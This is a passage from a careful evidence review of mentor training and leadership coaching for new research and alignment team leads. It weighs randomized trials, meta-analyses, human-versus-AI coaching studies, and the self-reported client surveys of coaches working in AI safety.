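Trained mentors' self-ratings rose 0.22 points more than untrained mentors' on a seven-point scale, a small difference that was the trial's main result. The gain was larger in the retrospective ratings because trained mentors rated their past mentoring lower. They may have learned what good mentoring involves, or they may have wanted to feel that the eight hours had been worthwhile, but we can't tell which from their ratings.

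The mentees' ratings are better evidence, and they are mixed. The before-and-after comparison found no clear effect, a result the paper's abstract leaves out, but it could have missed a small one because people use a rating scale a little differently each time. When mentees looked back and judged the change directly, those with trained mentors reported 0.19 points more improvement (p = 0.003). The paper reports many comparisons without adjusting for their number, but this difference would still be statistically significant after a correction for about fifteen. The course probably changed how some mentors behaved, by an amount their mentees could just about notice.

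Mentors and mentees also disagreed about how many mentors had changed. By the mentors' own accounts, the course raised the share who changed something by 45 percentage points, while by the mentees' accounts it raised the share who improved by only 11. Part of the gap could arise without either group being mistaken, because mentors were thinking of everyone they supervised and each mentee saw only one relationship. Some mentors probably also counted changes they had only intended to make.

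Mentors and mentees also disagreed about communication. Trained mentors rated their communication 0.53 points higher than before, a larger gain than they reported for expectations or career support. But communication was the only one of the six skills on which mentees, looking back, reported no significant difference. Anyone assessing whether a lead communicates better should therefore ask the team.

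There are other reasons for caution. Several of the researchers wrote the curriculum, and the team designed the rating scale to match it. The mentors were 283 volunteers from the 1,261 people the researchers contacted, and they had been mentoring for 15 years on average. The course might be more useful to new leads because they have more to learn, but they also have fewer past mistakes to discuss. The trial also ended too early to show whether mentees published more, won more grants or stayed in research.

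### Later trials and follow-ups

A small trial at the University of Minnesota included more beginners, and about 42% of its participants had been mentoring for five years or less. In *A randomized controlled pilot study of the University of Minnesota mentoring excellence*, Weber-Main, Shanedling and colleagues (2019) assigned 59 mentors either to training or to a two-page sheet of tips. The training combined an online module of about 90 minutes with five hours of workshops adapted from the course Pfund had tested.

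Three months later, trained mentors rated their skills 0.85 points higher on a five-point scale, while those who got the tip sheet rated theirs 0.17 points higher. The trained mentors' ratings for communicating effectively did not improve significantly more than the others'. Of the trained mentors, 72% said they had changed how they mentor, compared with 29% of the others. All the mentors were rating themselves and knew which group they were in. If mentors in Minnesota overstated the difference as much as those in Pfund's trial apparently did, mentees would have seen a gap of about 10 percentage points instead of 43.

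In Minnesota, the online module accounted for most of the gain in what mentors said they knew, but after finishing it only 42% planned to change anything. After the workshops, all 24 who answered planned to make changes. Reading about mentoring seems to be enough to learn the ideas, while talking through cases with colleagues gets people to act on them, or at least to say that they will.

Universities have since used the training widely, but most reports of it have no comparison group. *The role of mentors in addressing issues of work–life integration* found that 47 of 50 mentors at the University of Pennsylvania had changed their practice after training or planned to. The training may not account for all of these responses, because 53% of the untrained mentors in Pfund's trial also reported a change, a plan to change or at least a new awareness of their mentoring, perhaps just because they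 were asked about it twice in a year.

In *A randomized controlled trial of mentoring interventions for underrepresented minorities*, Lewis, Martina and colleagues randomly assigned 150 pairs to one of four options: training for the mentor, a peer group for the mentee, both, or neither. AI safety fellowships could use the same design to test whether it helps more to train busy mentors or to let juniors support one another.

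AI safety has more mentors than new team leads, so a trial with mentors is more plausible, but recruiting enough of them would be hard. The earlier estimate, based on Nanda's pace, was 125 to 156 mentors for the 2026 fellows. If mentors volunteered at the rate seen in Pfund's trial, only 28 to 35 would sign up. The real number of mentors is probably higher, because most take on fewer people than Nanda does. Even so, fellowships would probably have to make the course a normal part of mentoring and draw lots to decide who takes it first.

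### From laboratories to alignment teams

Pfund's results carry over best to fellowship mentors who, like the mentors in the study, supervise one person's research at a time and have little to do with pay or formal reviews. For them, eight hours of training on expectations, independence and careers is easy to try, and the curriculum is free. A team lead would also need only a small benefit to justify the time. By the earlier break-even calculation, a gain of about 0.05% from eight people would make up for the lost day.

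Most junior researchers in a laboratory are there to train and then leave. In Vitae's survey, 64% of research-only staff had fixed-term contracts and another 13% had contracts that depended on funding. The head of a laboratory helps people get their next job, whereas the lead of a company's alignment team usually wants them to stay, and may manage someone with more experience. Courses for laboratory heads are therefore weaker on performance reviews, promotion and pay, which an alignment lead has to handle if the team has no separate line manager.

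Laboratory heads also have unusual power over their trainees, who need them for a degree and a reference. An engineer at an AI company can more easily change teams or employers, so a survey of academics may overstate the harm a bad alignment lead could do. The difference is smaller in nonprofits and fellowships. Teichman found that AI safety employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they trust, so a fellow who wants one has good reason not to complain about a mentor. A lead would therefore be unwise to treat silence as approval, as laboratory heads may well be doing when they give their rosy accounts.

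Alignment projects usually take months, while a doctoral student may spend years on one project. An alignment lead can therefore try a better way of agreeing on goals, see how it went and try again within the same year. The agreements also go out of date sooner. A laboratory head might need only one careful conversation about expectations when a student arrives, but an alignment lead probably needs one at the start of every project.

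How a team is funded affects which parts of a course are useful to its lead. Many laboratory heads have to keep winning grants to pay their staff, and so do leads of small alignment nonprofits, who could use the same advice on budgets and applications. A lead inside an AI company more often has to persuade senior managers to approve another position. Cold Spring Harbor's sessions on negotiation may help with that, though a scientist negotiating for laboratory space is in a rather different situation.

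The biggest practical difference between new laboratory heads and new alignment leads is probably how fast their teams grow. A new laboratory head often starts alone and adds a student or two at a time, so early mistakes affect few people. Draganov recruited seven researchers at once, and Nanda took over an existing team. New laboratory heads also tend to know months in advance that they will have a group, and the American version of EMBO's course admits postdocs who have secured a faculty job but not yet started. Alignment leads often get no such notice, so an organization that expects to need another lead within a year should train one or two likely candidates before it has a vacancy.

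## How leadership coaching works and what trials show

A coach works on whatever one lead is struggling with, unlike a course, which gives every lead the same material. In randomized trials, coached people do better on average than people without a coach. Most participants rated themselves, though, and the few trials that asked colleagues to rate them found smaller gains.

### One engagement from start to finish

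Suppose Ruth has led an alignment team for four months and keeps redoing experiments run by Tom, a junior researcher. When one of his plots looks odd, she reruns the code that evening, fixes any errors she finds and puts her own version in the team's results. She often works until midnight. Tom has started handing in rough work because he knows she will redo it.

Ruth and a coach talk for half an hour to see whether they want to work together. They agree on six one-hour sessions, two or three weeks apart, and that what she says in them will stay private. Her employer is paying, so her boss joins a short conversation about the aims.

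Ruth says she wants to trust Tom more. The coach asks how she would know that she did, and after some thought she decides to count how many of his experiments she reruns. She reran five of his last six. By the end of the coaching, she wants to be rerunning only those that she and Tom have agreed on in advance.

Many coaches follow a set sequence in each session. One such sequence is CLEAR (contract, listen, explore, action, review), which Barger (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human coaches*, used for the sessions in an experiment. In Ruth's second session, the "contract" is an agreement to spend the hour on last Thursday's rerun. She describes it while the coach listens. Then the coach asks how many of her five reruns changed a conclusion, and she says one did. When the coach asks what Tom learned from it, she says he learned nothing because she never told him. Ruth realizes that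 she is afraid of publishing a wrong result, and that redoing the work herself is the only protection she has tried. For her action, she decides to spend 20 minutes with Tom before his next experiment to agree on two checks that would convince them both. At the end, the coach asks what might get in the way.

The plan works twice. Then, with a deadline close, Ruth reruns the third experiment at eleven at night. In the next session the coach asks what was different, and she says she skipped the 20 minutes because there was no time. She decides to keep the 20 minutes even when she is rushed, and to sit with Tom while he looks for the problem if a result still looks wrong.

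Before the last session, Ruth asks Tom what has changed for him. She has rerun one of his last six experiments. In the session, she and the coach discuss what she will do the next time she slips.

The coach has heard only Ruth's side. If Tom's experiments are unreliable, Ruth was right to check them, but a coach who doesn't know the research can't tell whether they are.

### Mentoring, therapy and consultancy

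The coach never told Ruth what to do. A mentor who had led a research team would have given her advice, perhaps to read Tom's plans closely and leave his code alone. A therapist treats distress, and would be the better choice if Ruth's fear of mistakes also kept her awake on holiday. A consultant would interview the whole team, work out what was wrong and recommend a fix, such as automatic tests that every experiment must pass.

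In practice the boundaries are loose, and many coaches will give advice if a client asks. Ruth's problem suits coaching because she already knows how to check an experiment and only has to stop doing all the checking herself. A lead who can't tell which of two projects is more promising needs help from someone with research taste.

The distinction also determines which studies count as evidence. In *What Can We Know About the Effectiveness of Coaching?*, De Haan and Nilsson (2023) looked for trials in which an independent coach helped healthy adults with their own, mostly work-related goals. They left out mentoring because mentors give too much advice and direction. They were not entirely strict, and included trials of driving instructors and of surgeons teaching students to stitch.

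### The average effect in randomized trials

De Haan and Nilsson pooled 39 samples from 36 randomized studies, with 2,528 people in total. The average effect size was 0.59, which would put the average coached person ahead of about 72% of those without a coach.

| Outcome or type of client | Samples | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.74 |
| Outcome: reaching goals | 10 | 0.82 | 0.46 to 1.19 |
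| Outcome: professional skills and performance | 13 | 0.67 | 0.33 to 1.02 |
| Outcome: wellbeing | 15 | 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.86 |
| Outcome: preparedness, such as confidence | 9 | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.70 |
| Clients: leaders | 7 | 0.54 | −0.01 to 1.09 |
| Clients: other employees | 11 | 0.67 | 0.32 to 1.02 |
| Clients: students | 13 | 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.78 |
| Clients: general adults | 5 | 0.84 | 0.26 to 1.42 |

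The differences between outcomes and between types of client could all be due to chance. The trials with leaders included only 343 people, and the interval for the effect in those trials just includes zero.

For an organization thinking of hiring a coach, the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new programme would probably fall, is more useful than the average. It runs from −0.19 to 1.38, so coaching may do nothing in one organization and a great deal in another. The share of women among the clients and the number of sessions together explained about 62% of the variation between trials beyond what chance would produce. The share of women was the clearer predictor. The effect was about 0.07 larger for every extra 10 percentage points, though de Haan and Nilsson warn that one large trial with only women may have skewed this result.

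The number of sessions made little difference by itself. It ranged from 1 to 16, with an average of seven, and de Haan and Nilsson suggest that organizations could save money by staying between four and eight. That range is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence for it comes from comparing different trials. People with harder problems may have had more sessions, which would hide any benefit from the extra sessions.

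An earlier meta-analysis by Jones, Woods and Guillaume (2016), *The effectiveness of workplace coaching*, covered 17 studies and found a smaller effect of 0.36. It excluded managers who coached their own staff and included studies without random assignment. The higher figure from the randomized trials is surprising, because weak designs usually exaggerate effects, as they seem to for management courses. Who was coached and what was measured apparently mattered at least as much as whether people were assigned at random.

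Two other meta-analyses also found positive effects from coaching. Nicolau, Candel and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of executive coaching on behaviors, attitudes, and personal characteristics*, reviewed 20 controlled studies and found larger effects on behaviour than on attitudes or personal characteristics, which is encouraging for someone like Ruth, who needs to change a habit. Cannon-Bowers, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Workplace coaching*, cautioned that a true science of coaching did not yet exist. These reviews draw on overlapping sets of trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had used separate trials.

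More recent reviews have focused on doctors. In a 2024 meta-analysis, *Individual and organizational interventions to reduce burnout in resident physicians*, coaching reduced emotional exhaustion by 0.24 standard deviations but had no clear effect on doctors' detachment from patients or their sense of accomplishment. These trials studied burnout and did not test whether anyone led better, though a less exhausted lead may well be a better one.

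### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Coaching appears more effective when clients rate their own results. In de Haan and Nilsson's data, the effect was 0.62 when clients rated themselves and 0.29 when other people rated them, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Clients may feel closer to a goal partly because they have spent hours talking about it. In a later trial, *A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026), clients and their line managers both rated the clients' progress on two goals. Their ratings were only weakly correlated (0.18 and 0.29), though managers don't see everything their staff do.

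Results on objective measures seem different, with an effect of 0.89 across eight samples. De Haan and Nilsson think one trial inflated this figure. In that trial, which found an effect of 2.41, nurses' own managers coached them in life-support skills. That sounds more like instruction than like the conversations Ruth had.

Students made up a third of the samples. They don't seem to have raised the average effect, because theirs was about the same as everyone else's. But most students have no one to manage, so evidence that coaching helps them reach their own goals is of limited use to a team lead.

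As in many studies of courses, the comparison group often got nothing or a place on a waiting list, so it's unclear whether six free hours to think about Tom would have helped Ruth almost as much. People on a waiting list also get coached eventually, which leaves no uncoached group to compare against later. In a 2026 pilot trial, *Effect of Physician Peer Coaching (PPC) on Burnout in Hospital-Based Physicians*, coached doctors were still better off three months after the sessions ended, but by then the researchers had offered coaching to the comparison group as well. Only eight of de Haan and Nilsson's 36 studies list a later follow-up at all, and only two of those went beyond seven months.

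The 2024 trial *Physician Coaching by Professionally Trained Peers for Burnout and Well-Being* assigned 67 doctors to coaching, but its main analysis left out the 15 who never had a session. Burnout fell by 21.6% among those who started and rose by 2.5% in the comparison group. If the excluded doctors were the busiest or the most burnt out, the coached group had an advantage before coaching began.

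Finally, trials that find no effect may go unpublished. De Haan and Nilsson found that less precise trials reported larger effects, which is the usual sign of this. When they applied a standard correction that estimates the missing results, the average effect fell from 0.59 to 0.32, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.52.

Even the corrected figure is rough, because both the pooled average and the correction depend on estimates of each trial's precision, and some of these look odd. A trial with 30 managers got the most weight in the average, slightly more than a trial with 327 people taking driving instruction, although a larger trial should normally be much more precise.

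Still, the corrected average, the effect in other people's ratings, and Jones's earlier estimate are all about 0.3, which seems a sensible guess for a well-run engagement with a willing lead. The true effect on what colleagues see could be smaller, because the 0.29 from other people's ratings has not been corrected for unpublished trials.

### What the client's team notices

Six of the 36 studies collected ratings from the client's subordinates or other colleagues, which give some evidence about leaders' behaviour, one of the levels on Kirkpatrick's scale. None of them lists a measure of what the client's team achieved, which the scale counts as results.

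Three of the six trials used only ratings by other people as outcomes, and their effects were small: 0.07 for middle managers coached by more senior managers, 0.15 for senior managers whose subordinates rated how they tried to influence people, and 0.27 for school principals. In another trial, senior managers rated their own goals, stress and wellbeing, and the effect was 1.60. The three trials that used only other people's ratings had at most 52 people each, so they could have missed a useful improvement, but they don't support the large effects that leaders report about themselves.

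The meta-analysis does not include the study closest to a new alignment lead's situation. In that study, Egan and Song (2005) gave external coaches to 54 new managers at a multinational retailer and compared them with 49 who had none. The coached managers' bosses rated them 0.6 standard deviations higher. The study started as a randomized trial, but according to de Haan and Nilsson, pressure from the organization and dropouts left the groups no longer fully random. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in who got a coach and who stayed.

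In *Coaching-Based Leadership Intervention Program*, Peláez Zuberbuhler, Salanova and Martínez (2020) studied 41 managers at a Spanish automotive company, 25 of whom got the programme first, and collected ratings from the managers' supervisors and 180 of their employees. The programme combined three individual sessions with a group workshop and feedback from an initial assessment, so the study can't separate the effect of the one-to-one coaching from the rest. An alignment organization that pays for coaching could also collect ratings from the team.

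### The relationship between coach and client

Coaches often say that the relationship matters more than the method. Researchers measure the relationship with a questionnaire on the "working alliance", a term from psychotherapy. It covers whether client and coach agree on the goals, agree on what to do in the sessions, and trust and respect each other. Ruth might score high on the first two because she and her coach agreed on something to count.

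A 2020 meta-analysis by Graßmann and colleagues confirmed that clients who report a stronger alliance with their coach also tend to report better results. *Rethinking directiveness in AI coaching chatbots* (2026) cites research in which agreement on goals and tasks predicted success about twice as well as the personal bond did.

None of this proves that a good relationship causes success. Ruth may like her coach because she no longer works until midnight. A hopeful, motivated client may get on with the coach and make progress, but might have made the same progress alone. The same person usually rates both the relationship and the results, often on the same day, so a good mood raises both scores.

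The trial by de Haan and colleagues shows how easily such a correlation can arise. The alliance, together with clients' initial hope, stress, confidence and similar traits, explained about 32% of the variation in success on the client's first goal. But this analysis included people on the waiting list, who had no coach yet and so had low alliance scores, averaging 35 against 67 for people with a human coach. The alliance score therefore partly reflected whether someone had been coached. Hope was the best predictor among the traits measured before coaching began, and explained about 13% of the variation on its own.

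Measuring the alliance between coach and client after the first session, before the client has made much progress, would make it less likely that progress had raised the ratings. It wouldn't rule out the possibility that motivated clients do well with any coach. To test that, researchers would have to vary the relationship at random, for instance by training a randomly chosen half of the coaches to spend longer agreeing on goals.

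Barger randomly varied whether 81 students thought their coach was a human or an AI. Each student chose a personal goal and had one 60-minute session. Some met a human coach, and others met a talking avatar that they took for an AI, although a human coach was answering. De Haan and colleagues report that the two groups found the coaching equally effective. Believing that a coach is an AI doesn't seem to make clients rate coaching as less effective, at least in a first session.

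De Haan and colleagues cite earlier research that advises against elaborate matching of coaches and clients by personality or background. A short introductory conversation is enough for a lead to start with a coach. If they still can't agree on a goal after two sessions, it makes sense to change coaches.

### AI coaches

AI coaching costs far less than human coaching, so it would help small organizations a lot if it worked equally well. The 2026 trial by de Haan and colleagues was the first to compare accredited human coaches with an automated one. Its 114 participants were leaders, nearly all from one international education company. In May 2024, one group had an hour a week with a human coach for four weeks, another was asked to spend an hour a week with a chatbot on WhatsApp, and the rest were on a waiting list.

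| Clients' ratings of themselves after a month | Human coach compared with waiting | Chatbot compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Success on first goal | 0.63 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Success on second goal | 0.75 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Stress (a negative number means less stress) | −0.52 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Confidence in their own abilities | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The chatbot's only good result, on confidence, disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. On the two goals, people with human coaches finished roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations ahead of those with the chatbot.

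Part of the reason is that people didn't use the chatbot much. Twelve of the 37 people in the chatbot group never used it, compared with one of 38 in the human group, and four of the twelve asked for a human coach instead. Chatbot sessions lasted about 18 minutes on average, or less than an hour and a half in total over the month. Leaving out the people who never used the chatbot raised its effect on the first goal to 0.42, which was still not significant.

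This trial has other limitations. The chatbot followed a partly fixed script and dates from May 2024, so it was much weaker than current systems. De Haan works at a centre that accredits coaches, and most participants were distant colleagues of his who knew he was running the study. People with the chatbot also knew that others had a human coach. An earlier trial with students, which Terblanche and colleagues published in 2022, found that a chatbot did help them reach their goals but did not improve their wellbeing.

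A newer experiment used a better chatbot and a more demanding comparison. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, recruited 517 working adults online and asked them to set three career goals for the coming month. A third first talked to a career-coaching chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, for about 22 minutes on average. Another third first spent at least 20 minutes writing answers to questions on much the same topics. The rest just typed their goals.

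Two weeks later, the people who had talked to the AI reported more progress than those who had no help, with an effect size of 0.33 (p = 0.016). But they were only 0.08 ahead of the people who had answered the written questions, which could easily be chance, since the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.35. A list of good questions may have given these people most of the benefit they got from the AI coach.

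The chatbot helped people write more specific goals, and they felt more accountable to it for their progress. Schimpf and colleagues think this feeling is its main advantage over a questionnaire. But they didn't randomly assign people to feel more accountable, so, as with the research on the alliance between coach and client, the evidence can't establish that the feeling caused any benefit. The analysis also covers only the 323 people who paid attention and returned after two weeks, and participants didn't have to be team leads.

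A lead who can't get a coach could reasonably start with the written version. Ruth might ask herself what she reran last month, what it changed, what Tom learned from it and what she will do differently with his next experiment. A colleague could hold her accountable by asking her about it two weeks later.

AI may be more useful for rehearsal. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) compared ways of teaching people to respond with empathy. Scores rose by 0.55 standard deviations after a video lesson, by 0.98 after practice with personal feedback from an AI, and by 1.26 after both. A lead could use this kind of skills training the evening before a difficult conversation about someone's poor work, but these gains don't establish that the colleague would notice a difference.

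In *Coaching presence as the foundation for the working alliance in AI coaching* (2026), people who used AI coaches at work found the AI good at structuring goals and tasks but missed the sense that someone was accompanying them, and they linked this to weaker trust. This may matter little when a team lead is planning their week, but more when they want to admit that they're afraid of publishing something wrong.

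*Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching* (De Vaan, Lobo and Srivastava, 2026) is a larger trial, registered in June and now under way, with about 200 people in a leadership programme at a large financial services firm. Half get certified human coaches and half get an AI tool built for developing leaders. The researchers will collect supervisors' ratings of job performance before and after the coaching, which runs until March 2027. Everyone gets some form of coaching, so if the two groups do equally well, it won't be clear whether both kinds helped or neither did. The trial can also reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the whole effect of coaching on what other people notice is probably smaller than that.

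## Coaching services used by AI safety researchers

Several coaches work mainly with people in AI safety and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others. Much of their coaching would suit any busy researcher, and only some of it is about managing people. In surveys, most of their clients say the coaching helped, and a few say it helped enormously, but none of the surveys included an uncoached group for comparison.

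### Coaches, mediators and directories

Lynette Bye has coached people in effective altruism since 2017. On her undated web page *What's holding you back?*, she offers help with setting priorities and protecting time for focused work. Clients commonly have 8 to 12 calls, usually two to four weeks apart. Her clients include managers as well as PhD students, software engineers and traders, so a lead who wants to talk about their team will have to bring it up.

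Adam Tury suits a new team lead better. He managed technical teams at Amazon and Bloomberg for more than 11 years and grew one group at Amazon from 8 people to 25. Since September 2022 he has coached people in effective altruism on managing staff, giving feedback and building trust.

Tee Barnett mostly coaches people who run organizations. His *Underinvestment at the top* (2022) describes working on the feelings and assumptions behind a problem, such as a leader's doubts about their own intelligence or a habit of criticizing a dysfunctional team without taking responsibility for it.

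Two services work with whole teams. Severin, a coach and communication trainer, mediates conflicts in AI safety organizations and helps teams that want to prevent them. Sync Coaching, run by a trained counsellor, aims to improve team cohesion.

| Service | What it targets | Format | Published price | Main clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynette Bye | Priorities, focused work, habits | 50-minute calls in blocks of four | $200 a call, less for those who can't afford it | Researchers and other professionals |
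| Adam Tury | Managing people, feedback, team performance | One-to-one coaching | Pay what you can, in an early pilot | Current and future managers |
| Tee Barnett | Emotional side of leading, relationships at work | One-to-one sessions, often every two weeks | $175 a session, through a 2022 scheme | Heads of organizations, senior managers |
| Severin | Conflict and communication | Mediation, after a free first call | €10–100 an hour, depending on budget | AI safety teams |
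| Sync Coaching | Team cohesion, interpersonal skills | Starts with a free call | Free first call | Teams and individuals |

*Advisors*, an AISafety.com directory last updated in March 2026, lists Sync Coaching as active. The listings for the other four are older or undated, so a lead should check that they still take clients. The directory has little else for leads, since 15 of its 19 active entries offer advice on careers or on how to contribute to the field. Robertson (2025) introduced the directory in *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* as a way for newcomers to find such advice.

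The table of coaches at eamentalhealthnavigator.com is a better place to look. According to Mental Health Navigator's 2025 update, the charity handed the list over to Julia Wise, a longtime supporter of the project, and separated the coaches from the therapists. Tury argued that everyone should use this one list because visitors can filter it and read recommendations from past clients. The person running a rival list worried about relying on a single source. Tury's view seems right for someone starting a search, though a recommendation shows only that a client was pleased.

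Cheaper coaching programs are usually temporary. In 2022, Training for Good's *Apply for Professional Coaching* offered four one-hour sessions, about three weeks apart, with Barnett or one of two other coaches. Barnett later trained coaches himself, and Tee Barnett Coaching Training matched clients with nine trainees who charged $50 to $100 an hour for three months. *TRAILBLAZERS* subsidized coaching from January to March 2025 for women early or midway through their careers, including those preparing for a first leadership role.

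*High impact leadership coaching program applications open* describes a 2023 group programme for founders and senior directors, with 12 sessions planned over six months. Parag Prasad, a business coach, led it, with Barnett and Tury among the guest coaches. Participants were to try methods such as written areas of responsibility in their own organizations, then discuss what had gone wrong. The programme wasn't open to mid-level managers, a rule that would have excluded many alignment leads at large companies. The organizer planned to compare employees' ratings of their leaders before and after the programme, because coaches can end up producing moments of epiphany instead of better performance.

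### Bye's client surveys

Bye has published the most data. Her *Impact report for Effective Altruism Coaching* (2019) covers her first year and a half of coaching, when she held more than 800 sessions with over 100 people. About half of her clients at the time worked on threats to humanity's survival, mainly on AI safety and policy, and some were at DeepMind.

She surveyed clients after every four sessions. Across 48 answers, they reported that coaching had given them an average of 16.4 extra productive hours in the past month. She also asked how large a grant they would have been equally happy to receive instead of their last four sessions, and the 45 answers averaged $1,522.

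Bye is cautious about these figures. Most people don't track their time, and clients may want to please her or to feel that the sessions were worth it. People may also seek a coach when things are going unusually badly. If a researcher who normally gets 100 productive hours a month drops to 80, signs up, and is back at 96 a month later, they may credit the coach with 16 hours they would have regained anyway. Bye adds that some clients had struggled with the same problem for a long time, which makes it less likely that they would have recovered without coaching.

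Clients' behavior is better evidence than their statements. Bye's clients signed up for four sessions, and 93% completed them. About half continued after that, and those who paid her full rate, then $125, were as likely to continue as those who paid less. They clearly thought the coaching was worth the money, but Bye points out that they may have enjoyed the sessions without getting more done.

Bye estimated that she had produced at least $720,000 of benefit at a cost of $370,000 in her time and other people's funding. If clients gained only half as many extra hours as she assumed, the benefit would no longer cover the cost. But she left out any gain from clients choosing better work, which she believes is the larger part of her impact.

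Her *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 annual review* reported that the average value clients put on four sessions had more than quadrupled to $6,857, while the median had risen by only a quarter, to $1,000. The average rose much more than the median because a few clients gave very high values, including one of $100,000. Only 43% of the clients who started in 2020 answered the survey, compared with 81% of those who started in 2018, which would have inflated the results if satisfied clients were more likely to reply.

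The benefits seem to fade at least partly after coaching ends. Current and recent clients (8 people) reported an average of 26 extra productive hours a month, while those who had stopped more than a month earlier (14 people) reported 11. Bye had found earlier that after a year, former clients couldn't remember which things they had learned from her and which they had learned elsewhere.

A reader suggested that Bye run a randomized trial comparing her clients with people she had no time to coach. Bye replied that she takes on everyone she thinks she can help, so there is no suitable group to compare them with. Randomly assigning some clients to a waiting list would create one, though she also said that paying clients have limited patience for her data collection.

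### Barnett's trial with twelve leaders

Between November 2021 and February 2022, Barnett gave free coaching to people who led organizations or held senior posts in effective altruism. He planned 15 trials and got usable data from 12. Nearly all the trials had four sessions, and the average trial took about six and a half hours in total.

Some of the changes participants described are ones a new team lead has to make. One person approached an important conversation with an employee more positively. Others learned to judge themselves by the whole team's output, or got better at saying no. On average, participants thought they had accomplished 13% more over the past month, but the median was 5%, and one person said 75%.

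Participants would have needed an average grant of $5,879 (median $2,000) to be as happy without the coaching. The trials cost about $27,000, or $2,250 for each of the 12 participants. The benefit was more than twice the cost if we trust the average, but the median participant valued the coaching at slightly less than it cost. By April 2022, six of the 11 who wanted to continue had begun paid or subsidized sessions.

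Another coach asked in the replies whether the benefits of only about seven hours of coaching would last even a month. Nearly everyone had filled in the survey between two days and three weeks after the fourth session, or sooner, so the trial didn't measure whether they did. Barnett accepted this and said he took the idea of a follow-up seriously. He was comfortable claiming that coaching was valuable while it was going on, but he didn't want to predict what would happen afterwards.

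The same coach suggested that a third party do the evaluation. Barnett was interested, but worried that an outsider might choose the wrong measures and put too much weight on them, which could unfairly damage a coach's reputation. That worry is fair for measures like hours or dollars, but it's a weaker argument against asking participants' staff whether their boss had changed. Barnett himself listed reports from colleagues as something to try.

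He also raised the objection that clients who badly want to improve may convince themselves that they are improving, as people who go from one self-help conference to the next sometimes do. To guard against this, he asks clients what they would have done without coaching, and he sells sessions one at a time so that they can stop whenever they like. Selling single sessions doesn't help clients who wrongly believe they are improving, because they have no reason to stop. He also conceded that 12 happy clients might be too few to support a claim about what the whole community needs.

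The coach who questioned the evaluation also wondered whether leaders were the right people to help. In his made-up example, coaching might raise a leader's lifetime impact from 100 points to 130, and that of someone with unused talent from 5 points to 17.5. The leader gains more in total, but the other person gains more in proportion. Barnett agreed that people early in their careers could benefit greatly, and said he had started with leaders because their results would be easier to show to funders.

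### Coaching for MATS fellows

In summer 2023 MATS employed five coaches for its 60 fellows, a service it called Scholar Support. Rocket Drew, Juan Gil and colleagues (2023) report that 49 fellows used it, for 3.4 hours on average. In written feedback, fellows most often mentioned help with careers and with deciding what to do first. The coaches helped fellows with their own productivity and plans, so the results are limited evidence on whether coaching makes someone a better lead.

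The coaches seem to have provided value that mentors did not. Only 15% of users thought that their mentor could have provided nearly all of the value of coaching, given enough time, and 55% doubted that their mentor would spend more time on them if asked. Ten fellows used half of all the coaching hours, averaging about eight hours each, compared with two for the other users.

Drew and colleagues reused Bye's question about a grant. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. A few very high answers can produce a gap like this. One MATS fellow put the value at $40,000 and confirmed that it wasn't a typo, mentioning help with choosing projects and with difficult periods. About 30 people seem to have answered the survey's question on productive hours. If as many answered this one, the $40,000 answer alone raised the mean by about $1,250.

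The same pattern appears in all four sets of answers:

| Survey | What people valued | Mean | Median | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bye, to mid-2019 | Four sessions | $1,522 | $800 | Not given |
| Bye, mid-2019 to October 2020 | Four sessions | $6,857 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Barnett | The whole trial, usually four sessions | $5,879 | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Drew and colleagues | All support over the summer | $3,705 | $750 | $40,000 |

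The mean is the right figure in principle for an organization that pays for everyone's coaching, because one huge benefit can make up for many small ones. A lead deciding whether to book sessions should expect something nearer the median. But the mean depends on one person's figure of $40,000, which nobody can check. An organization can work around this by giving every new lead two or three sessions and paying for more only if the lead can point to something that has changed.

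People are also willing to spend more of a hypothetical grant than of their own money. Bye's clients in 2020 said they would have paid an average of $774 out of pocket for four sessions, slightly less than the $800 they would cost at the price on her website.

### Who pays

Bye's practice relied on grants at first. In 2018 she received about $40,000 from grants and $30,000 from clients, and in 2019 four in five clients paid a reduced rate. According to a forum entry, her organization, *Effective Altruism Coaching*, received $70,000 in grants from Effective Altruism Funds. By 2020, several employers had arranged to pay for their staff's coaching, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group in Berkeley. Training for Good likewise charged people who could use an employer's budget the full $175 a session and let everyone else decide what they could afford.

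Barnett paid for his trial with money from individual donors after institutional funders had turned it down or proved a poor fit. Funders told him that the most skilled people in effective altruism could already afford coaching. He replied that people can't judge a service they have never tried, and that some fear colleagues would disapprove of the expense. Both reasons seem plausible, but a free first call, which Bye and others already offer, lets people try coaching before they buy it, which solves much of the first problem. Employers can ease the fear of disapproval by telling staff that coaching is a normal use of the training budget.

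People without such an employer have had fewer options. In March 2024, Nonlinear, an organization that supports AI safety projects, invited people in the field to apply for money to pay for coaching, therapy, classes or books. *Funding opportunity for personal/professional development for those working in AI safety* (Tury and Billingsley, 2024) publicized the offer four days before the deadline. AISafety.com now lists Nonlinear's free career advice as inactive.

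A year later, Jared Lucas sought $42,000 on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, to give 15 to 20 researchers three months of coaching each, mainly to reduce burnout. That is $2,100 to $2,800 a person, close to what Barnett's trial cost. His proposal, *Transformational Coaching for AI Alignment Researchers* (2025), needed at least $25,000 and raised nothing. Lucas had coached only 20 people in three years and planned to measure success through feedback and testimonials, so donors had little evidence to judge the proposal by. Its failure therefore isn't strong evidence that funders reject coaching in general.

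### Whether the coach needs to know the field

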